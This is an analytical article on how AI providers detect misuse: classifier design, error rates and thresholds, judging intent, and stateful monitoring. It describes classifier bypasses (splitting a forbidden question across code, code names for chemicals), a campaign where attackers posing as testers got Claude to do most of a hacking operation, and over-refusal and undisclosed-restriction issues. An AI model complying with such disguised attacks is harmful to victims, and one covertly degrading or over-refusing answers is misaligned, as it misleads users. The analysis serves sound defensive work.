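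Anthropic trains its classifiers using a constitution, a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one for chemical weapons that lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. A language model writes example requests and answers for each category, and the developers add translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques before training the classifiers on the examples. When a new threat appears, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

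The original system had two classifiers. One checked the prompt, and the other scored the answer after every token and stopped it if the score crossed a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody found a single method that drew reasonably detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The attacker behind one apparent success had benefited from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

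The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers built a new version. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The human attackers never tried to break this version, so their failure against the prototype is only indirect evidence that the new version was secure.

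Cunningham and colleagues later found two ways to get around the original design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question across a long piece of code and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also tell the model to use harmless-sounding names for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looked safe on its own. The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with the prompt, and then reduced the computation it needed by using the layers described above.

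| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original two-classifier design | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two layers of classifiers | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. The probe passes 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier, and the final score for that traffic is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Combining them works well because they tend to make different mistakes. The researchers also trained the probe on its average score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one alarming word would not be enough to flag an answer.

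The refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, beginning on 1 December 2025, during which the system scored real queries without acting on them. One refusal in 2,000 queries (0.05%) is low, but the paper's comparison with the earlier 0.38% overstates the improvement. The original design refused only 0.073% of queries when the researchers reran it, and the version without a probe refused slightly fewer than the final one.

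The evidence on security is weaker than the table suggests because it rests on so few findings. Attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final system, and eight in about 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems combined. At the original system's rate, they would have found about 19, so the newer designs look stronger. But some of the questions and rewards changed between tests, and the counts are too small to rank the three.

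### Sending requests to a weaker model

A false positive does less harm if the user still gets an answer. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic usually reroutes it to an Opus model that is less capable in the risky area. At the June 2026 launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). According to The Decoder, more than 95% of sessions were unaffected.

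Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology blocked because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic knew the block was catching many harmless questions. In August, it rewrote the constitution to allow more benign uses and retrained the classifier, which cut biology rerouting by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly stay with Fable, while virology, toxicology and molecular design go to Opus 5.

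Fable 5.1 followed in September with about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Some of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable search for software vulnerabilities, so the figure overstates how much the classifier itself improved. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said the interventions were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

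Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes what currently happens when a classifier triggers a switch to Opus. In the Claude apps, a notice explains the switch and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays on Opus until the user changes back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also check files, web results and stored memories, so text the user didn't write can cause a switch.

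Petra's request for a router exploit would go to Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards and might also refuse. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are not rerouted to another model. API customers have to turn on rerouting themselves. If they don't, they receive a refusal that includes the category of classifier responsible, according to Anthropic's developer documentation.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that limited the model's help with developing advanced AI models without telling users. After a backlash from researchers and developers, the company reversed its decision not to tell them by the next day, Fortune (2026) reported. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but argued that Anthropic should drop this category of restriction entirely.

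Keeping restrictions secret makes it harder for attackers to learn what gets through. But an honest user who doesn't know about a restriction can't object to it, and may trust an answer that the provider has deliberately made worse. Anthropic now also discourages probing by charging for some requests that it blocks before any output, in the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest. This makes large automated attacks more expensive, though an innocent user will occasionally pay for a refusal.

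### Blocking at once or scanning afterwards

Only a real-time check can stop a harmful answer from reaching the user, but it has to work quickly, often before the answer is complete, and its false positives interrupt legitimate users. A later scan can use slower models and compare several sessions before the provider decides whether to act against the account.

Whether it is better to block traffic immediately or scan it later depends partly on how much help the user needs. OpenAI expects someone developing a biological weapon to need repeated, tailored help with several steps, so a later scan has a good chance of catching them before they finish. A criminal hacker may need only one working exploit, which makes immediate blocking more important.

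In 2025, OpenAI tested its account enforcement on two days of traffic from people it had asked to attack ChatGPT agent. The pipeline queued every active attacker for high-risk human review, and staff banned them all. This is good evidence that the pipeline could catch persistent attackers, but the test included no ordinary users, so it couldn't measure how many innocent people it would ban.

Some monitoring falls between the two. Astra's misalignment monitor runs alongside the model's work and checks for actions the user didn't ask for, such as deleting data. It can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harm may occur first. Providers can also vary the timing by account. Making everyone wait for a check to finish before seeing an answer would annoy most people, but the wait is easier to justify for users the provider has already flagged.

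### Screening without stored data

A provider can still screen traffic in real time for customers with zero data retention, because their prompts have to pass through its computers to get an answer. It can run its classifiers at that point and then discard the text. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, screening these customers' outputs for dangerous biology and chemistry and reserving the right to act on what it found.

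Amazon similarly screens traffic on Bedrock, its cloud service for running models from several developers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a fully automated system that classifies prompts and outputs without storing either. The system looks for recurring behaviour in the classifiers' results, and Amazon may share anonymised results with the model's developer. If hash-matching or a classifier detects apparent child abuse material in an image, the system blocks the request and may report it.

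For other possible violations, Amazon may email customers to ask how they are using the service, and it may suspend those who don't reply or won't comply. Because Amazon has no stored conversation to examine, the customer's explanation may be some of the best evidence available.

A provider that discards the text also can't run a better classifier on last month's traffic or check whether an old flag was correct. It may struggle to connect related requests, too. For example, some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so OpenAI's misalignment monitor can check each one and send an alert, but it can't combine them into a single history or pause the conversation automatically.

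Anthropic plans to solve this by leaving the records with the customer. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic said would roll out in phases from autumn 2026, customers store the data on cloud infrastructure they control, and by default their own staff do any human review. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Customer-run review should work well for a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee. It is less reassuring if the customer itself is misusing the model, because the reviewers would work for that customer.

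## Setting thresholds when misuse is rare

In the earlier example of 10,000 accounts, more than two thirds of those flagged were innocent, and that share grows as misuse becomes rarer. Running several checks in a row can fix this if the checks make different mistakes.

### From error rates to precision

Three numbers determine precision: the base rate *b*, the recall *R* and the false-positive rate *F*. Of all accounts, a share *b* × *R* are guilty and flagged, and a share (1 − *b*) × *F* are innocent and flagged. Precision is the guilty part of that total:

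precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It is easier to use with odds. Before any flag, the odds that an account is malicious are *b* to 1 − *b*, and a flag multiplies them by *R*/*F*. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a flag multiplies the odds by 180. Even with evidence that strong, if one account in 10,000 is malicious, a flagged account has only a 1.8% chance of being malicious.

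Network defenders faced this problem long before AI chat products existed. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network that logs a million events a day, of which about 20 are traces of an intrusion. Even if a detector caught every trace and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless events, about a third of its alarms would be false.

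Lowering recall to 70% in that example reduces precision only from 66% to 58%. Making false alarms ten times as common instead reduces it to 17%. When misuse is rare, a provider that wants reliable flags should therefore focus mainly on reducing false positives. Axelsson also thought that staff would quickly learn to ignore the alarms, including the real ones, if precision was low.

### Three checks in a row

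Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. It runs a cheap classifier on all of them, a slower classifier on whatever the cheap one flags, and human review on whatever remains. (The numbers are invented, and the table rounds them.)

| Check | Recall | False-positive rate | Malicious accounts left | Innocent accounts left | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheap classifier | 90% | 0.5% | 900 | 50,000 | 1.8% |
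| Slower classifier | 90% | 2% | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Human review | 95% | 5% | 770 | 50 | 94% |

If the provider banned everyone the lightweight classifier flagged, it would ban about 50,000 innocent users to stop 900 malicious ones. After all three checks, it bans about 820 accounts, 50 of them wrongly. But recall falls from 90% to 77% (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95), so the provider misses about 230 violators.

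Human review has the highest false-positive rate of the three checks, but its decisions are the most precise because nearly half of the accounts that reach it are abusive. If reviewers checked all 10 million accounts at the same error rates, they would flag about 500,000 innocent users as abusive.

The same arithmetic supports OpenAI's practice of giving higher-risk accounts a version of Astra that refuses more. In a group where 45% of accounts are malicious, a new check with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would flag mostly malicious accounts, with about 97% of its flags correct.

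### When the checks share their mistakes

Innocent accounts that the first classifier wrongly flags are often more likely than other innocent accounts to be wrongly flagged by the next check, but the table assumes they aren't. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 wrongly flagged accounts belong to security testers like Petra, whose work looks like an attack. The slower classifier flags 80% of the testers and 2% of the rest, which leaves 4,900 innocent accounts for human review. Reviewers who can't see the testers' contracts then wrongly judge half of the remaining testers and 5% of the others to be abusive, a total of 2,045 accounts.

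The provider now bans about 2,045 innocent users instead of 50, and precision falls from 94% to 27%. A test on randomly chosen innocent accounts would barely reveal this. The testers' accounts make up only 0.05% of all accounts, so the slower classifier's overall false-positive rate would still be about 2%.

There is some evidence that detectors share mistakes. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over by planting instructions in material the agents read. Three of the detectors made more mistakes on innocent sessions built to be hard cases than on ordinary ones. One flagged 39% of the hard cases and 12% of the ordinary ones. Running two such detectors in a row would help less than one would expect from their separate error rates.

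When the checks make the same mistakes about guilty accounts, however, more violators reach human review. If the slower classifier missed only violators that the first one had already missed, 90% would reach review instead of 81%. Ideally, the checks would miss the same violators but wrongly flag different innocent accounts.

OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate our safeguards", according to its system card. Anthropic's probe and separate classifier also tend to make different mistakes. But Cunningham and colleagues measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it is unclear whether the probe and the classifier would also disagree about an innocent chemist's requests. They did find that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

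### How flags build up on one account

A false-positive rate of 0.05% per message means one wrong flag in every 2,000 innocent messages. Anthropic's latest published classifier system refused real queries at about this rate. An innocent user has a 1% chance of at least one flag after 20 messages and a 63% chance after 2,000 (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰). A provider that acted on the first flag would mostly punish people for heavy use.

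Waiting for a third flag lowers that 63% to about 8%, but if all 10 million accounts in the example were equally busy, about 800,000 innocent users would still reach three flags. A provider can do better by comparing the number of flags with the number of messages, or by counting only recent flags.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses a similar problem in network security. When few users are hackers, responding to every signal costs too much, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise.

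The 8% figure also assumes that false flags are independent, but often they aren't. Petra's five requests about one router could produce five flags from a single misunderstanding. A provider that treats those flags as independent evidence will be much too confident that she is an attacker.

### How sure a provider needs to be

Let *p* be the probability that an account is guilty. Acting against it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of acting against an innocent user. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

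*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001) derives this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and points out that refusing a large card payment can be rational even when the payment is probably legitimate. With the paper's illustrative costs, a bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%, but a $20 payment only once it exceeds about 34%.

A ban needs a higher threshold than a warning because it harms an innocent user much more. Suppose a warning does 1 unit of harm to an innocent user and prevents 20 units of harm when given to a guilty one. The provider should then warn when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Suppose a ban does 200 units of harm to an innocent user and prevents 70 units when given to a guilty one. Compared with a warning, the ban does 199 more units of harm if the user is innocent and prevents 50 more if the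 user is guilty, so the provider should ban only when the probability of guilt exceeds 199/249, or about 80%.

In the three-check example, a flag from the faster classifier (1.8%) justifies neither a warning nor a ban. A flag from the slower one (45%) justifies a warning, and only human review (94%) justifies a ban.

The rule can give alarming results when the possible harm is very large. If banning a guilty user would prevent 100,000 units of harm and the only alternative were to do nothing, the threshold would fall to 0.2%, and the provider should ban all 50,900 accounts that the cheap classifier flagged. Few people would accept that, and a provider usually has better options. Blocking the dangerous answers while someone reviews the account may prevent most of the harm, and it harms innocent users much less than a ban would.

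Meta has tested a system that chooses among responses in this way, described in *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025). It predicts how much abuse and inconvenience would follow from each possible action, such as doing nothing, showing a CAPTCHA or blocking the request. Compared with hand-written rules based on classifier results, it reduced automated data collection by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook without measurable harm to ordinary use. Data collection by bots is common, so the system soon learns which responses work. An AI company would get much less feedback about something as rare as weapons development.

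The right threshold also depends on the severity of the violation. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta then concentrated its automatic searches on illegal and high-severity content, and waited more often for a user's report before acting on lesser violations. Mistakes in the United States fell by about half, while violating content stayed rare and its prevalence barely changed in most categories. AI providers can't rely on reports as much, because often only the user sees the conversation.

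The cost rule also requires a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Suppose a classifier trained on examples that are half violations gives an account a score of 0.99. If one account in 10,000 is malicious, Elkan's formula for correcting scores when the base rate changes gives a probability of about 1%.

Many companies nevertheless set thresholds on the raw score. TSPA, a professional association for people who work in online safety, gives the example of a system that removes posts scoring above 0.99 and sends those between 0.8 and 0.99 to human reviewers. The same thresholds might work well for spam, which is common, and very badly for a rare kind of misuse. TSPA adds that companies may choose a threshold based on how many cases their reviewers can handle. That keeps the queue manageable, but a user's chance of a ban then depends partly on staffing.

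### Measuring the errors

A provider can estimate precision by rechecking a random sample of the accounts it acted on. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company does this for Facebook and Instagram posts. People label the sampled posts, sometimes with two people labeling the same post and a third settling disagreements, and Meta reports the result as a range. If an AI provider rechecked 400 randomly chosen bans and found 376 correct, it could estimate its precision at 94%, give or take about 2 percentage points.

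Such an audit misses any mistake that the auditor repeats. Someone who read Petra's conversation without her contract would probably confirm the ban.

Overall precision can also be high when precision in one category is low. Suppose a provider issues 1,000 bans for spam, 99% of them correct, and 100 for hacking, 60% of them correct. Its overall precision is 95%, but 40 of the 50 wrongful bans are for hacking. According to *False Positive Volume* (2025), Meta estimates mistakes for each type of violation separately and then adds them up.

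The choice of denominator affects the reported error rate even more. Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people posted in one quarter, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. By the middle of 2026, its precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so roughly one action in 12 was a mistake. Both figures could easily describe the same system, because the first is a share of all posted content and the second is a share of enforcement actions. The first is more reassuring to people who post innocuous content, but precision is more useful to someone whose post has been removed.

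Random audits measure recall poorly because missed violators are rare among unflagged accounts. Providers instead run seeded tests, in which they feed known violations through the system and count how many it flags. If it flags 90 of 100, its recall for that kind of violation is probably between 82% and 95%.

OpenAI tested Astra's misuse monitor on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not seen in real traffic. This is a sensible mixture, but testers can include only violations they have found or imagined, so an attacker with a new method may be much harder to catch than the test results suggest.

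A provider can also log a new classifier's decisions on live traffic without acting on them, as Cunningham and colleagues did in a month-long trial. Their classifier flagged 0.05% of queries. Because almost all queries are innocent, the false-positive rate could hardly have been higher than that, even if every flag was wrong. But precision could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and a provider has to read the flagged conversations to estimate it.

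Silent trials need a lot of traffic. Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38-point rise in refusals on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. At a rate of 0.05%, the same sample would contain only two or three. They also let violators carry on, and can't show how users would change their behaviour once the system began to block them.

### Why precision on a test set doesn't carry over

Developers usually give a test set a much higher share of violations than real traffic contains, so that they have enough to measure recall. In the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test examples. Adding violations raises precision, which depends on both violations and benign examples. It doesn't change recall, which is calculated only from violations, or the false-positive rate, which is calculated only from benign examples.

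One of their own detectors caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of innocent sessions.

| Share of sessions that are attacks | Precision |
|---|---:|
| 50% | 80% |
| 2% | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |

The detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, so it would score a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen innocent session about 88% of the time. AUROC is the same however rare attacks are, so it doesn't reflect the 12 false alerts the detector raises for every true one at a 2% attack rate. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) found a similar problem when language models judged whether other models' answers were covertly manipulative. GPT-4.1's precision was high when manipulation was common but dropped sharply when only 5% of cases were manipulative.

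A provider can correct for a different base rate with Bayes' rule, but that correction is not enough if the innocent examples differ too. At a 2% attack rate, that detector's precision was 11.7% when all the innocent sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard cases. The same caution applies to the 65% precision that OpenAI reported for GPT-5's biology monitor.

New products can also make a threshold unreliable. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the software tools their detector had learned to recognise, its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% at the same threshold. A provider that gives its model new tools should probably recheck its thresholds before it bans anyone for using those tools.

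Sometimes a system refuses a smaller share of live traffic than of the data used to set its threshold, which favours the provider. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and both refused a smaller share of Anthropic's live traffic.

The base rate is often a guess. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict unethical behaviour, assumes a rate of 8%, based on earlier estimates of how many real queries are malicious, and describes this as only a proxy. At that rate, the cheap classifier from the three-check example would have a precision of 94% on its own, compared with 1.8% at a rate of one in 10,000. A provider might therefore reasonably act on a single flag for a common, minor violation but require much more evidence for a rare one.

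### What stricter biology safeguards cost

Comparing SecureBio's results for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol shows how one kind of error can fall while the other rises. The results come from BioTIER, a test of 542 biology prompts written by experts, which SecureBio describes in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refused, of requests designated for refusal | 66.2% | 82.9% |
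| Allowed, of benign requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra missed about half as many harmful requests as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it wrongly refused almost five times as many harmless ones. If one biology request in 1,000 is harmful, then among a million requests Astra would stop 167 more harmful ones than Sol and wrongly refuse about 37,000 more harmless ones. That is roughly 220 extra wrongful refusals for each additional harmful request stopped. The extra refusals are worthwhile if answering a harmful request does more than 220 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. That seems likely for help with making a virus more dangerous, but doubtful for general questions about toxins.

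OpenAI's own tests of the two models without their classifiers show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Astra handled 99.8% of the most severe biology prompts safely, up from 94.3%, while refusals of benign prompts rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are different models with different safeguards, so comparing them doesn't show that every gain in safety requires a tradeoff this large. A better classifier can reduce both false positives and false negatives. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the best models on BioTIER refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts.

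The rate of wrongful refusals also depends heavily on which harmless requests the testers choose. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested models on routine research tasks and found that they refused between 7% and 74% of them. OpenAI's API blocked 40% of these tasks for GPT-5.5. LatchBio sells software to biologists, so it has an interest in fewer refusals, but its tasks may well resemble a scientist's daily work more closely than a set of short questions does.

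OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. That figure doesn't show whether the change was worthwhile, because it doesn't separate attackers from people like Petra. OpenAI lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, so each false positive does less harm, which justifies a somewhat lower threshold for blocking.

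## Judging intent from prompts, histories and outside evidence

Suppose three people ask a model how a program can read the passwords saved in a web browser. A student wants to know for a course on malware, a defender wants to detect such programs, and a criminal wants to steal passwords. If all three type the same sentence, a classifier that receives only that sentence has to give them the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

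A user's stated reason for a request doesn't help much in judging intent. *SRD-GUARD* (2026), a proposal for exposing disguised requests, points out that a claimed research purpose or defensive motive may be genuine or a cover for something harmful.

Models also respond inconsistently to stated purposes. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu et al., 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in benign, dual-use and malicious versions. Models often handled one version of a task safely and another unsafely, and rewording a dual-use request without changing its meaning could change the result. They were less consistent when asked for an explanation or troubleshooting than when asked for a plan. The test was easier than real life in one respect, because its malicious prompts made their purpose clear, which a careful criminal would avoid doing.

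### What the policies ask

For the password request, a provider can ask separately whether the content is harmful, whether the person means harm, and whether the person could cause it.

Most rules are about the content or what the user does with it. OpenAI's biology categories for GPT-5, for example, applied whether or not the user was honest. The company's ban on fraud is about conduct, so an investigator has to establish that an investment scheme is fake, but not how its operators feel about their victims. A few rules depend on purpose, such as OpenAI's ban on malicious hacking and Anthropic's ban on requests with a stated malicious purpose.

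Classifiers are getting better at judging content. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues built an activation monitor that caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a monitor that read the text caught 72.7%. But *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026) argues that a judge needs to consider both the prompt and the response, since users can disguise the purpose of a prompt and a legitimate answer can discuss dangerous things.

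A user's ability to do harm rarely determines whether they have broken the rules. For example, a scammer violates the fraud rule even if they are incompetent. Capability matters more when a provider decides which cases to investigate first or whether to call the police, a decision OpenAI faced in the Tumbler Ridge case in Canada.

Anthropic's investigators rank hackers with a score from 0 to 100 that adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) applies it to 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero on any of them reduces the whole score to zero. With addition, an inexperienced user who means no harm but accidentally produces a working, self-spreading exploit still gets a score that investigators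 will notice.

This is a sensible way to decide what to look at, but a high score isn't proof of guilt. An actor's technical sophistication was also a poor guide to risk, correlating at only 0.28 with the rest of the score.

### Five cases in biology

Dual use is hardest to judge when the user is a working scientist. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five biology cases in which users got around the company's regional restrictions. In one, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity, which could help vaccine developers or make the virus more dangerous. Based on the application, the researchers appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated further because of this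 combination, even though the classifier had already blocked every exchange.

In another case, a user had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application about how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable immune defences. The classifier let the application through. Its stated aim was to understand how to weaken a virus, but the same findings could help someone strengthen one.

The other three cases involved bird flu, venoms and toxins. The toxin researcher told Claude to describe the agents vaguely in progress reports. That looks suspicious, but scientists can have ordinary reasons for secrecy, such as a patent or a rival laboratory.

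Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It banned the accounts behind the venom and toxin projects for breaking its rules on where Claude is available. A breach of those rules is much easier to establish than a motive, but the bans don't show what the company would do about an identical project in a country it serves.

Even knowing exactly what a user intends might not settle such a case. Most of the thousands of scientists who worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research. An institution's reputation isn't decisive either. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

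The company concludes that classifiers can't reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Vetting would help, but the bird-flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, so a reviewer would still have had to decide whether the research itself was acceptable.

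### Evidence from the rest of the account

When a request is ambiguous, a provider can look at what else the account has done. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the account is malicious, just as a flag does.

**Repetition after a refusal.** *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls near-duplicates of refused requests a "strong indicator" of attempts to get past safeguards. But people also rephrase when they think the model has misunderstood them. An honest biologist may do so often, because models refused many routine research tasks in LatchBio's tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of malicious accounts and 20% of innocent ones keep rephrasing. Because repetition is then three times as common among malicious accounts, seeing it triples the odds that an account is malicious, raising a 1.8% chance to about 5%. Under the costs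 assumed earlier, that is just high enough for a warning but far too low for a ban.

**Escalation.** The same paper suggests watching for sudden changes in a session's apparent purpose, such as a move from general questions to running code. Ordinary projects can change this way too. Requests from Petra, the freelance security tester, went from invoices to a router exploit in three weeks because she had found a client.

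The type of activity an account escalates to may be more informative. Guru and colleagues found that the clearest marker of a high-risk hacker was lateral movement, or using one compromised computer to reach others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all 832 accounts in the study. But Anthropic had already banned all of them, so the comparison can't show how well lateral movement separates criminals from authorised testers, who also do it.

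**Named targets.** A name gives an investigator something to check. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations in the plans and operations of a hacking group it linked to Russian espionage, including government ministries, embassies and defence companies. That list would be hard to explain as one consultant's client base. A single name is much weaker evidence, since Petra's target, a router manufacturer, was also her employer. An investigator can infer even less from the absence of a name, because someone who writes malware may choose the victims later.

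Account metadata such as language, location, active hours and payment details can connect accounts or contradict a user's story. But it is weak evidence of motive, and many people hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN) for ordinary privacy.

An account may not correspond to one person. The account used to produce the orthopoxvirus application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so its history mixed their work together. In a case involving military drones, Anthropic linked nine accounts to one Russia-based group, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. The company says it bans every account it can link to an operation of this kind. This makes it harder for the group to continue, but it also means that a mistaken link would get an unrelated account banned.

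**Earlier messages and documents.** Some of the best evidence of intent comes from what users write for their colleagues. A Russian procurement manager asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, which Anthropic says looked mundane individually. The manager also had Claude write briefings for a director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Such documents can also mislead, because a journalist or fraud investigator may paste in someone else's.

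**The user's stated job.** Users occasionally incriminate themselves. In the romance scam that OpenAI reported in February 2026, some users identified themselves as scam workers, such as by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. Claims that make a user look innocent are weaker evidence, since anyone can type them.

### When attackers claim to be testers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which a model acted on such a claim. The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators got Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presenting the work as defensive testing. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed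 that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

Tasks such as scanning for vulnerabilities or checking whether a password worked looked legitimate in isolation. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

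An authorised test run by AI agents could also be fast and sustained, so the volume alone didn't disprove the operators' story. But a real testing firm would have had permission from the organisations it was attacking. A provider needs to check for that permission, and Anthropic now accepts client references and contracts for this purpose from small firms applying for its Red Team tier.

A verified document is much stronger evidence than a claim. If 70% of attackers and 70% of honest testers say they have permission, the claim doesn't change the odds of malice. Suppose instead that 60% of honest testers can produce a contract that the client confirms, but only 1% of attackers can. A confirmed contract would then divide the odds of malice by 60, lowering the chance that Petra is an attacker from 45% to about 1.3%.

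Even genuine credentials can't rule out abuse. An extortionist in Anthropic's September 2026 report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies they had broken into and extorted. Public credit for finding a vulnerability is one way for an established firm to qualify for the Red Team tier.

### Stateful monitoring

A stateful monitor combines evidence across messages, sessions or accounts, so it can catch a project whose individual steps look harmless, as many did in the espionage case. Deciding which evidence to keep is difficult, because a large provider can't have a language model reread a user's whole history each time a new message arrives.

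*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects attacks spread across accounts by grouping similar requests. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and adds it to the nearest group. If the request is suspicious enough, or if its group has collected several moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the group's most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to an attack. The system adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

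The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns, each spread over several accounts, among innocent conversations. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

| Innocent traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10 times the attack traffic | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times the attack traffic | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
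| 100 times the attack traffic | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor was better in both settings and caught campaigns after fewer harmful steps. But real attacks are probably much rarer than in these tests, so with a false-positive rate of 1.47%, most flags on live traffic would be wrong. A provider could therefore use such a monitor to choose cases for review but not to ban people automatically.

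Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the system with full knowledge of how it worked. They found weaknesses that the researchers used to improve it. The monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, which it wasn't designed to do, because attackers tended to reuse variations of the same prompt in different sessions.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tracks what a single user ID has obtained over time, whatever reason the user gave. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. For phishing, the list might include a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. A language model reads the assistant's output from each session and records a 1 for each component the output contains and a 0 for the rest. Magnet combines these records so that a component stays at 1 once any session has produced it. If an attack has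 four components and two sessions score 1000 and 0010, the combined record is 1010, or half the components. Magnet flags a user whose combined record reaches a chosen share of the components.

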